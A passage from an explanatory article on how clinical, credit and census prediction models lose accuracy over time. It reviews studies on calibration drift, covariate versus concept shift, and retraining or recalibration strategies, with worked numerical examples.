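AUC doesn't show whether predicted risks are too high, but anyone who uses the probabilities themselves would notice. A hospital with average results in 2011 would have had 63% fewer deaths than EuroSCORE predicted. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of doctors who recommend a biopsy when the predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates the risk, the doctors will perform many unnecessary biopsies.

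A newer version of the model, EuroSCORE II, did not fix the problem. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested it on Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 in three-month intervals. The model overestimated mortality throughout, with 0.50 to 0.95 observed deaths for each predicted death, while its AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.89.

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared EuroSCORE II with five machine-learning models in the UK. They trained the five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on operations from 2017 to 2019. All the models got worse over time, EuroSCORE II markedly so. The comparison gives the new models an advantage because they learned from recent UK patients, whereas EuroSCORE II dates from 2011.

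Their main score also makes the cause of the decline hard to see. It is the geometric mean of five measures, including AUC, a measure of calibration and F1. A reviewer of Dong and colleagues' paper objected, in published comments, that these measures assess quite different things. A fall in the combined score could mean that the models ranked patients less well, that their predicted probabilities were less accurate, or only that fewer patients died, since F1 depends on the death rate.

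### Cardiovascular risk over a decade

AUC sometimes falls when a model is tested on later years. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) predicted the five-year risk of heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease from the records of 1.1 million patients in England. They gave each patient a random starting date, trained on patients with dates up to 2000, and tested on each year's patients from 2000 to 2010.

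The study compared seven models. Three used the predictors of established risk scores (QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN) in a standard survival regression, and three were random forests with the same predictors. The seventh, BEHRT, is a neural network that reads a patient's diagnoses, medications, tests and procedures in chronological order. BEHRT performed much better on a random split, with an AUC of 0.954 for heart failure compared with 0.895 for QRISK3.

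Every model's AUC fell as the test patients' dates moved further from the training period, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. BEHRT and the random forests lost more AUC than the regressions, but BEHRT remained the best model throughout. So BEHRT's larger raw drop is not a reason to prefer QRISK3, just as a larger rise in RMSE was not a reason to reject the ensemble of house-price models.

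Calibration also got worse, especially for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose frequency changed substantially. The features changed little, with a population stability index below 0.1 for all except blood pressure and smoking status. Li and colleagues conclude that concept shift may have played an important part in the decline. This is plausible, but they did not test the old models and newly trained ones on the same patients, so some of the fall in AUC may have come from later patients being harder to tell apart.

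This first replay also uses more recent training data than would be available in real use. The outcomes of patients from 2000 were not complete until 2005, so nobody could have used these models in 2001. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second replay with a five-year gap. They trained on patients from before 2000, allowed five years for the outcomes, and tested on patients from the following year. They then moved everything forward one year at a time, which gave five models and five test sets.

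The AUC now varied by less than 2% across the test years, but calibration hardly improved over the first replay. Li and colleagues conclude that updating a model can correct for concept shift but not for a change in how often the disease occurs. The claim about disease frequency is too general, because a model fitted to patients with the new rate would learn it. In this replay, however, five-year outcomes took so long to observe that every updated model was still more than five years behind its test patients, and the frequency of heart failure had changed again in the meantime.

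### Predicting income from census data

Medical records may be unusual because treatments, payment rules and diagnosis codes change so often. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced the Folktables datasets, Ding, Hardt and colleagues used US Census survey data instead. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 2014 data from across the country to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested the same model on each year up to 2018.

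Accuracy fell slightly over the four years. The gap between the shares of white and Black people whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000 stayed almost constant, including for models that Ding and colleagues had adjusted using 2014 data to reduce it. Moving a model from one state to another affected both accuracy and this gap much less predictably.

Part of the decline probably comes from the income threshold, which stayed at $50,000 while wages rose. Someone with the same age, education and occupation was therefore more likely to be above it in 2018 than in 2014. A threshold that rose with the median wage might have produced a smaller drop. The replay has no new model for each test year, so it doesn't measure how much of the decline retraining would have recovered. Four years is also too short to tell a lasting decline from a temporary dip.

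### Error as a function of a model's age

All these replays follow models from particular calendar years, so an unusual year such as 2020 can dominate the result. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) instead measured how errors change with a model's age, regardless of the year it was trained.

The study used 32 datasets, each with a numerical target. These covered temperature and humidity in the Swiss city of Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the next day's closing price of 11 US stocks. Four kinds of model were tried on each dataset, for a total of 128 model-dataset pairs: a penalized linear regression, a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network.

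For a single simulated deployment, they picked a random date and trained the model on the year of data before it. They then picked a random age, up to half the length of the dataset, and tested the model on data from that much later. The result is the relative error,

E = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training)

where both errors come from test data. They repeated this 20,000 times and plotted E against the model's age, with curves for the median and the upper and lower quartiles.

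Suppose a model starts with an R² of 0.9, the top of the range that Vela and colleagues required. If E rises to 2 and the variance of the target stays the same, R² falls to 0.8. If the RMSE doubles, E is 4.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, and the errors followed several patterns:

- **Little or gradual change.** Some models had almost the same error for several years, even on data with strong seasons or a downward trend. In others the error rose slowly.
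- **Sudden failure.** One neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose steeply. A linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate.
- **Growing spread.** The median error stayed fairly low, but the gap between the upper and lower quartiles widened, so an individual model's performance became harder to predict.
- **Yearly cycles.** Errors rose and fell over 365 days, even for some flight and waiting-time models whose data had no obvious seasons. With three months of training data instead of a year, a weather model had stronger cycles and higher peaks.

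In a few cases the errors also clustered around certain values, which Vela and colleagues compare to the attractors of chaos theory. The clusters could also arise simply because the data alternate between a few typical conditions, since models trained under one condition and tested under another will tend to have similar errors.

A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of the rows it receives, so if that distribution stays the same, the expected error does too, however old the model is. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that drift in the data cannot fully explain the degradation and that its true causes lie in the models. They reason that they had avoided datasets with abrupt changes in the target, but a smooth graph of the target does not rule out changes in the features or in how the target depends on them.

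The experiment does show that the same shift can ruin one model's predictions and barely affect another's, as in the earlier example with y = x². Something similar may have happened to the tree models when share prices rose above any price in the training year.

### How 91% and 9.7% can both be right

One difference between the studies is what they count. Vela and colleagues counted each pair of model and dataset once, across all dates and ages, while Ji and colleagues counted every year of every outcome separately. If each of Ji and colleagues' outcomes is counted only once, 75 of the 242 (31%) were affected in at least one year, which narrows the gap between the two studies.

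The difference in measures cannot explain the rest of the gap by itself. Vela and colleagues compared a model's later error with its own earlier error, without training a new model for the later date. That raw drop in performance flagged only 72 of the 1,010 insurance tasks, or 7.1%, fewer than the retraining gain did.

The time gap probably matters more, because Ji and colleagues only compared models from neighboring years, while the simulated deployments could last several years. A model that loses 0.004 in AUC each year would never have counted as affected in the insurance scan, even though it would have lost 0.02 after five years.

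The thresholds also differ. An insurance task had to show a statistically significant difference of more than 0.01 in AUC. Vela and colleagues do not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation. In a separate analysis of two datasets, they treated a model as accurate as long as its E stayed below 2, but do not apply that limit to the 91%. If any upward trend was enough, random variation alone would have made about half of the pairs count as degraded.

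Finally, the targets and metrics differ. Mean squared error rises whenever predictions are too high or too low overall. If every flight at an airport leaves ten minutes later than it used to, an old model's error grows even if it still correctly predicts which flights will have the longest delays. Such changes don't affect AUC, as seen with the heart surgery models. A scan of the insurance data for losses of calibration might well have found more than 9.7%.

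The insurance scan is the closer comparison for a lender that refits its model every year and only needs to rank applicants. Its 4.7% for the years before 2020 suggests that a year's delay often does little harm. The simulations by Vela and colleagues are closer to the situation of a delivery company that uses the same model for three years and promises customers an arrival time. Neither study's percentage applies directly to these companies, because the first comes from one insurer's patients and the second from 32 datasets that the researchers picked from four industries.

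## Deployed systems and the causes of a drop

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Replays use archived records, which staff have had time to complete and correct. A model in use runs on the data available at the time, and people have to respond to its output. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported getting too many alerts. Epic Systems, which supplies the hospital's record-keeping software, also supplied the model.

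In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain that the COVID-19 pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from the virus. One author chaired the committee that made the decision, so the account is first-hand, but it includes no figures.

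Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

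The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen from 9% to 14% with no extra alerts. The 410 extra alerts a day may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the size of any raw drop is unknown, and there may not have been one. Nurses had extra work whether or not accuracy fell.

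Finlayson and colleagues also list less dramatic causes of shift. A routine software update can change the definition of a variable, and hospitals record sepsis more often when insurers pay more for it. The right fix depends on the cause. After a software update, the hospital may only need to correct how the new variables map to the old ones, but if a disease becomes more or less common, the model may need recalibration.

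### A year of live predictions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested a different model at the same hospital. The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017. Each day it estimates a patient's risk of developing a *C. difficile* infection, a bacterial infection of the gut. From July 2020 to June 2021 it scored 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which involved an infection. Staff never saw the scores, so the scores could not influence the outcomes.

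The model's AUC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. The drop could reflect changes in patients or care, but the data also came from different sources. The earlier records came from a research database, which receives data a day to a week late and after extra processing, while the live predictions used a separate feed with a delay of less than eight hours. After the year ended, Ötles and colleagues therefore extracted the same 2020–21 stays from the research database and scored them again.

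| Year and data source | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUC rose by 0.005 from one year to the next when the data source was held fixed, but switching to the live feed lowered it by 0.016. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, instead worsened mostly over time, by 0.023, with only 0.003 due to the feed.

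Ötles and colleagues calculated the Brier scores from each patient's highest daily score, and fewer than 1% of patients became infected. Giving every patient a probability of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's scores were therefore much too high to serve as probabilities in either year, and the increase in the Brier score mostly means that the model gave higher scores to patients who never had the infection.

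The estimate of the overall drop in AUC is also imprecise, at 0.011 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056. Ötles and colleagues resampled each dataset separately, but a paired bootstrap would have compared the two data sources more precisely.

To find the cause of the drop, Ötles and colleagues took the first half of the test and replaced one group of live features at a time with the versions from the research database. The AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.787 when they replaced medication history, to 0.774 for current medications, and to 0.772 for locations in the hospital. The two systems processed location codes differently, which the hospital could correct. Medication orders are a harder problem because doctors often cancel or change them, and the research database may show only the later version. The team switched to records of the drugs that patients had received, which change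 less.

Retraining on newer rows from the research database would not fix this mismatch. A replay would not reveal it, because its training and test rows come from the same archive.

### Six models at two German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found much more stable results. They trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital (189,775 cases) and at a heart and diabetes center (180,976 cases). Training ended in 2017 at the community hospital and in 2018 at the center, and the tests ran through 2021.

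AUC did not differ significantly between test years for any of the six models. For kidney injury at the community hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The net benefit of acting on the predictions, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, also did not differ significantly at the relevant thresholds. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic.

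This was a replay, although the same group had earlier compared the models' results on past records and in live use. Averaged over the three conditions and two hospitals, AUC at discharge was 0.948 on past records and 0.942 live. The task was easier than Michigan's in one respect. Diagnosis codes don't record when sepsis or delirium began, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after the onset. The researchers also chose the training and test years partly to avoid years with mislabelled cases, which removes one change that a deployed model might face.

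Published cases cannot show how often deployed models fail. A hospital is more likely to report that it switched off an alert than that an alert still works. Vendors have an incentive to report successes instead, and several of the German study's authors work for Dedalus, a maker of hospital software. Ötles and colleagues point out that few researchers publish results from live use.

### *AI Gone Astray*

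Commercial models are hard to study because outsiders can't inspect them. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) therefore built their own versions of two commercial sepsis models for an investigation by the news outlet STAT. One used more than 40 kinds of features from Epic's model, including lab results, medications and diagnoses. The other used the features of Dascena's model, which are age and six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature.

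Yang and colleagues used data from about 50,000 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. For each set of features, they trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes the hourly measurements in order. Both models used 24 hours of records to predict whether sepsis would begin six hours later. They were trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested unchanged on later periods. The table gives the average AUC of three runs.

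| Features and model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic features, RNN | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic features, regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena features, RNN | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena features, regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

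The RNN with Epic's features ended up performing little better than chance. Yang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, the same switch that divided the MIMIC-IV admissions into two groups in the earlier study of unlabelled shift. The models had learned only from the old codes, so after the switch a patient with diabetes could have the same row as one without it. This is a change in recording, like the new formula for kidney function in the insurance claims.

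To test this explanation, they removed the nine features that relied on the codes and retrained the models. The RNN's AUC in the last period rose from 0.525 to 0.671, recovering about 0.15 of the 0.20 it had lost. The same change raised the logistic regression's AUC only from 0.626 to 0.633. The new codes therefore explain most of the RNN's drop but almost none of the regression's.

Yang and colleagues also say that the codes had not improved overall performance, which is true of the RNN but not of the regression. On a random split of all years, removing the codes lowered the RNN's AUC only from 0.787 to 0.783, but it lowered the regression's from 0.724 to 0.669.

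The second cause they examined was a change in clinical practice. Their definition of sepsis bases the time of onset partly on when doctors order both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Over the years, staff took fewer cultures in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission. Screening tests for MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. Patients may have become ill just as early as before but been tested later, which would change the prediction target without any change in the disease.

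Clinicians told Yang and colleagues that the hospital group's acquisitions and partnerships might have brought in different patients and changed how staff took cultures. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much of the drop came from the change in testing. They also did not train new models on the later periods, so it is unknown how much retraining would have helped.

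Yang and colleagues got the figure of 0.525 from a model they built from a published list of Epic's features, not from Epic's own product. They could not find some of the features in the database, and they did not simulate any retraining by a hospital. The experiment is better evidence about how the choice of features affects the drop. Vital signs mean much the same in every year, and models that used only vital signs and age lost 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for models that used Epic's full set.

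### Splitting a drop by reweighting

Yang and colleagues had to guess the cause before they could test it. A more general approach splits the increase in a model's loss into a covariate part and a concept part. The researcher reweights the old rows so that their features match the new distribution, then calculates the old model's loss on them. The covariate part is the increase from the model's loss on the unweighted old rows to its loss on the reweighted ones. The concept part is the remaining difference between the reweighted loss and the loss on the new rows.

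Suppose that in the earlier example of the advertising campaign, default rates also rose in 2024. The lender's crude model predicts that everyone will repay, so its error rate in any group equals that group's default rate.

| Time in current job | Share of loans, 2023 | Share of loans, 2024 | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 10% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| Two years or more | 90% | 70% | 8% | 9% |
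| All | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.7% |

The error rate has risen by 5.5 percentage points. To match the 2024 shares, each 2023 loan in the first group counts three times and each loan in the second group counts 0.78 times. The reweighted error rate is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 8% = 11.6%.

The covariate part is therefore 11.6 − 9.2 = 2.4 points, and the concept part is 14.7 − 11.6 = 3.1 points.

With many features, there are too many kinds of row to count, so researchers train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones. If there are as many old rows as new ones and the classifier gives an old row a probability p of being new, the row's weight is p/(1 − p). In the example, p is 0.75 for the first group, so its weight is three.

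The lender could instead reweight the 2024 loans to match the 2023 shares. The error rate would then be 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 9% = 10.9%. This makes the concept part 1.7 points and the covariate part 3.8, so concept shift accounts for 31% of the increase instead of 56%. The two answers differ because the default rate rose most in the group whose share grew.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing either year by comparing the outcomes on a shared distribution. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new densities of the features, the shared density is proportional to

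p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both years have many rows. In the example, the first group makes up 16% of the shared distribution. Moving from the 2023 shares to the shared ones adds 0.7 points, the change in default rates adds 2.1, and moving on to the 2024 shares adds 2.7. The concept part is now 39%. This is a reasonable compromise, but the percentage still depends on a convention.

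A large concept part also does not mean that retraining will help. Most borrowers in both groups still repay, so a new model trained to minimize error rate would also predict repayment for everyone. Retraining would therefore leave the error rate unchanged, however the lender splits the 5.5 points. A lender that used predicted probabilities would gain from retraining, because the old model's default probabilities are now too low.

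The method fails where old and new rows do not overlap. If some 2024 applicants earn more than anyone in the 2023 table, reweighting cannot show how the model would have done on such people in 2023. Cai and colleagues attribute errors on these applicants to covariate shift, although the relationship between income and default may also have changed. In the Lending Club data, the features almost reveal a loan's period, so an attribution would depend heavily on the few old loans that resembled the new ones.

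Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, turns reweighting into a procedure for banks. Many banks track the KS statistic, the largest difference between the shares of defaulters and repayers who score below the same cut-off. The bank first uses a bootstrap to check that KS has fallen by more than its tolerance, allowing for sampling error. It then reweights the old loans to match the new mix of products. For example, if credit cards rise from 20% to 40% of loans, each old card loan counts twice. If the fall is still too large, the bank reweights by the other features and treats only the remaining fall as possible deterioration of the model.

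Following this order can keep a bank from rebuilding a model in response to a new sales strategy. But Wang tested the procedure only on simulated data, and the remainder can include anything the table does not record.

### Which part is larger in real tables

Liu and colleagues applied the shared-distribution method to XGBoost models in their benchmark, WhyShift. The table shows the six natural shifts they selected as examples, including the two from US health coverage data described earlier.

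| Prediction | Training data → test data | Fall in accuracy, points | Concept part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health coverage | New York State, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Severity of traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
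| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues' main conclusion is that concept shift dominates in tabular data. In 169 pairs of training and test data where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift caused most of the fall in 80% or 87% of the pairs (the paper gives both figures). But this result is mostly about differences between places. Their temporal data come from a single task, and its fall in accuracy from 2010 to 2017 was too small to be included in the 169 pairs. They also note that, among the natural shifts, covariate shift was prominent only over time.

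One pair of years is too little evidence to conclude that changes over time are mostly covariate shift. The end of Medicare payments for inpatient consultations, for instance, was a clear concept shift. A lender therefore cannot assume either covariate shift or concept shift just because its test data are newer.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a missing column could explain some of the concept shift. Between California and Puerto Rico, P(Y|X) for income changed most among college graduates in fields such as business and education. Jobs in those fields often depend on communication, so the researchers added a column for English proficiency, which the Census Bureau had collected but the benchmark had left out. The fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent concept shift was therefore a difference in how many people spoke English well. The same column made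 no significant difference between California and South Dakota, so a modeller who knows that a column is missing still has to work out which one to add.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, instead emphasize label shift, a change in how often an outcome occurs. Across 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model, that change and accuracy on familiar data together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on new data. This need not contradict Liu and colleagues, because both covariate and concept shift can change how often an outcome occurs. The 15 shifts are all between groups such as schools, regions or types of insurance, not between years. The benchmark also includes only tasks with a significant change in accuracy, so it cannot show how common such changes are.

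### Estimating a drop before the outcomes arrive

All these attributions need outcomes from the new period. Under covariate shift, however, the reweighted old loss already estimates the new loss. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact without estimating a full density ratio. The method divides each feature and the model's predictions into ten bins, then chooses the weights closest to equal that give the old rows the same share in each bin as the new rows. Across several shifts, its estimates of the new error were 30% to 70% better than those of competing methods.

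Like the PSI, matching each column separately can miss changes in how columns vary together, unless these also change the distribution of the model's predictions. The weights also give no reliable estimate if, because of concept shift, no single model can do well in both periods.

Operators of a deployed model may need to explain a change in its output, such as a sudden rise in alerts or a fall in loan approvals. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the size of subgroups. In one breast cancer dataset, a random forest's average predicted probability of malignancy was 25.3 percentage points lower for later cases than for those from January 1989. Most of the decrease came from a larger share of samples with a low score for normal nucleoli, a feature of the cells. This explains why the predictions changed but does not show whether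 they became less accurate.

Reweighting and its alternatives can both fail when there is a fault in the data pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. If users listen less, their activity counts fall and more of them cancel. If the step that joins users to their listening records fails, the counts fall to zero for many users who are as active as before. The counts can look the same in both cases, but users are more likely to cancel only in the first case.

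Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and estimated the F1 of a LightGBM model without using the new outcomes. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which matches each new row to an old one and assumes that the outcome has stayed the same. The table shows the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that F1 had not changed.

| Change | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
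|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join for half of the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was very accurate when users had really changed, but after a failed join it was worse than assuming no change. This was because it gave extra weight to earlier users with no activity, who were in fact likely to cancel. Optimal transport did poorly in the opposite case, when users had really changed. When users had changed and a join had also failed, both methods were worse than assuming no change.

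Their solution uses the pipeline's monitoring, such as a record of which rows failed to join. They introduce the same fault into old rows with known outcomes, account for the change in users separately, and estimate performance with and without the fault. The difference is the expected gain from repairing the pipeline, which the company can compare with the cost. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the fault and the change in users separately generally improved the estimates. The method works only if the company recorded the fault, because a failed join that the monitoring missed still looks like a loss of interest among users.

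## Trials of retraining and recalibration

Repairing a data pipeline helps only if the records are wrong. If the patients or borrowers themselves have changed, the operator has to update the model. That can mean anything from shifting all its predictions by a constant to retraining it from scratch.

### What each update changes

The smallest update corrects only the overall level of the predictions. Let p be the old model's probability for a case and z = ln(p / (1 − p)) its log-odds. The corrected probability is

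p_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁z)))

In an intercept correction, the modeller keeps the slope β₁ at 1 and estimates only β₀ from recent cases with known outcomes, whereas logistic recalibration involves estimating both. According to course notes from the University of California, San Francisco, these methods suit black-box models because they need only the old predictions and the outcomes.

Suppose a model gives every surgical patient a 6% risk of death, but only 3% die. The log-odds have to fall from −2.752 to −3.476, so the intercept correction β₀ is about −0.72. The correction is slightly different if the predictions vary. If half of the patients are at 2% and half at 10%, the average is still 6%, but a β₀ of −0.74 is needed to bring it down to 3%, which changes the predictions to 1% and 5%. The same correction would change a prediction of 50% to 32%.

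A slope below 1 moves extreme predictions toward the middle. With β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 0.8, for example, 90% becomes 85% and 10% becomes 15%. A positive slope keeps the cases in the same order, so neither correction can change the AUC within the group that receives it.

To change the order of the predictions, the modeller has to refit the model's own parameters. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, a 2023 paper on monitoring computer systems, distinguishes two ways of choosing the rows for refitting. A sliding window keeps only the most recent rows, while the full-history approach keeps all the old rows and adds the new ones.

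### Six years of emergency visits

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested full refits of an XGBoost model at a hospital in Perth, Australia. The model predicts whether the hospital will admit an emergency patient, using what the triage nurse records on arrival. Its features include age, urgency, main complaint and the time since the patient's last visit.

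The researchers trained the model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it unchanged on every quarter from 2018 to 2023, a total of 455,496 visits. They also retrained two other versions, one every quarter and one every six months, on all visits up to that point. Each version made predictions only for visits later than those it was trained on.

Some features changed considerably. The population stability index for the main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, and the index for time since the last visit was above 0.25 in most quarters after 2020, as patients came back more often. Other features hardly changed; average age, for instance, rose by only 1.7 years. A classifier could distinguish the 2016–17 visits from later ones with an AUC of 0.701.

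The table shows results for 2016–17 and averages for 2018–2023. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates among patients with similar predictions. Bed error is the difference between predicted and actual daily admissions.

| Measure | Original model, 2016–17 | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
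| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the last two bed errors.)

The original model's AUC was higher in the later years than in 2016–17, and retraining raised it by another 0.018. The original and retrained versions performed similarly in 2018, and the gap widened most after the third quarter of 2020. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. Some of the gain may come from more data, because by the end the retrained versions had more than four times as many training rows as the original.

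The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, so the original model's bed error was about 12% of admissions, and retraining every six months reduced it to about 6%. But the measure seems to let errors on different days cancel out. The original model's error in its best quarter was only 0.47 beds, while chance alone would make even perfectly calibrated predictions wrong by about four beds on a typical day. The bed error therefore mainly measures whether predictions were too high or too low over a whole quarter, which an intercept correction addresses, but Williams and colleagues did not test one.

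Bed error also rose over time in both retrained versions. Williams and colleagues point out that recent changes have little weight in a training set that contains the full history. By the last refit, the latest 12 months made up about a seventh of the rows. The admission rate rose from 28.1% in 2022 to 32.5% in 2023, or about nine extra admissions a day. A model trained mostly on earlier years would miss any part of that increase that the features did not explain.

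Retraining every quarter had no measurable advantage over retraining every six months. Williams and colleagues compared the schedules by quarter, because both versions have the same training rows when they predict the first and third quarters of each year, and the quarterly version has newer data only in the second and fourth. Its advantage in those quarters, relative to the others, was 0.0009 in AUC (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0034). For bed error, the estimate was −0.12 (−0.71 to 0.46). The two versions' average bed errors differed by a larger amount, 0.46, so most of that difference must also have been present when they had the same training rows. Randomness in training is a more likely cause of it than the schedule.

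Retraining every six months was probably worth it at this hospital, because staff learn quickly whether a patient needs a bed and refitting XGBoost on a few hundred thousand rows takes little compute. A full refit was necessary to improve the ranking of patients, but the study does not show that it was necessary to improve the bed forecasts.

### How many new cases an update needs

Few operators have 75,000 new cases a year with prompt outcomes. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, studied a much smaller population, lung transplant recipients in the United States. They fitted a logistic regression for death within a year to 2,853 transplants from 2007 to 2009, then updated the model in several ways and tested it on 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in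 the second.

Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. An intercept correction estimates one number from these data, while a full refit estimates 15. The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter with different amounts of recent data. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope near zero means differences between the predictions are almost meaningless.

| Data for each update | Intercept correction, AUC | Intercept correction, Brier score | Refit, AUC | Refit, Brier score | Refit, calibration slope |
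|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.570 | 0.118 | 0.02 |
| 2 quarters | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.588 | 0.115 | 0.36 |
| 4 quarters | 0.607 | 0.113 | 0.594 | 0.114 | 0.53 |
| 8 quarters | 0.608 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Without updates, the AUC was 0.603, the Brier score 0.118 and the slope 0.79. Refitting on one quarter made the ranking worse and left the Brier score unchanged. In seven of the 24 quarters, one of the risk factors did not occur in any patient, so its effect could not be estimated. The intercept correction worked well even with one quarter of data. With 60 deaths among 456 patients, the standard error of β₀ is about 0.14, less than half the 0.35 change in log-odds that corresponds to the fall in mortality.

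All of these models were weak. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of 0.115, better than the original model without updates and only slightly worse than the corrected one. The trial is better evidence on how to correct the level of predictions than on how to keep a strong model accurate.

The results agree with the theory of window length, in which a longer window reduces sampling error but uses older data. In a linear regression, sampling error is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the error from drift stays the same, a model with 15 parameters needs a window about 2.5 times as long as an estimate of a single average, provided both windows are fairly long. Refitting the transplant model still benefited from using data going back eight quarters.

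The theory also implies that skipping a refit does proportionally more harm when data are plentiful. The Perth results are a weak test of this, although they seem to contradict it. Adding one quarter to five years of history keeps all the old rows and increases the total by only about 5%, so the models refitted quarterly and half-yearly are almost the same. The refitting schedule might matter more with a one-year window.

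For the transplant model, the best update frequency depended on the type of update. When Schnellinger and colleagues refit the model using only the data since the previous update, less frequent refits had a higher AUC because each had data from more patients. The AUC was 0.570 with quarterly refits and 0.601 with refits every two years. Intercept corrections did not need the extra patients and became outdated when made too rarely. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, which adds up the discrepancies between predicted and observed deaths across risk groups, rose from 29 with quarterly corrections to 70 with corrections every two years.

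Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, varied the number of new cases. They built a score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of US high school students and applied it to four later surveys, up to 2023. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. About 10% of students reported an attempt in the past year, so a sample of 250 contained only about 25 such students. Refitting the score on 250 students lowered the median AUC by 0.036 to 0.043, and an intercept correction did better in all 50 repetitions.

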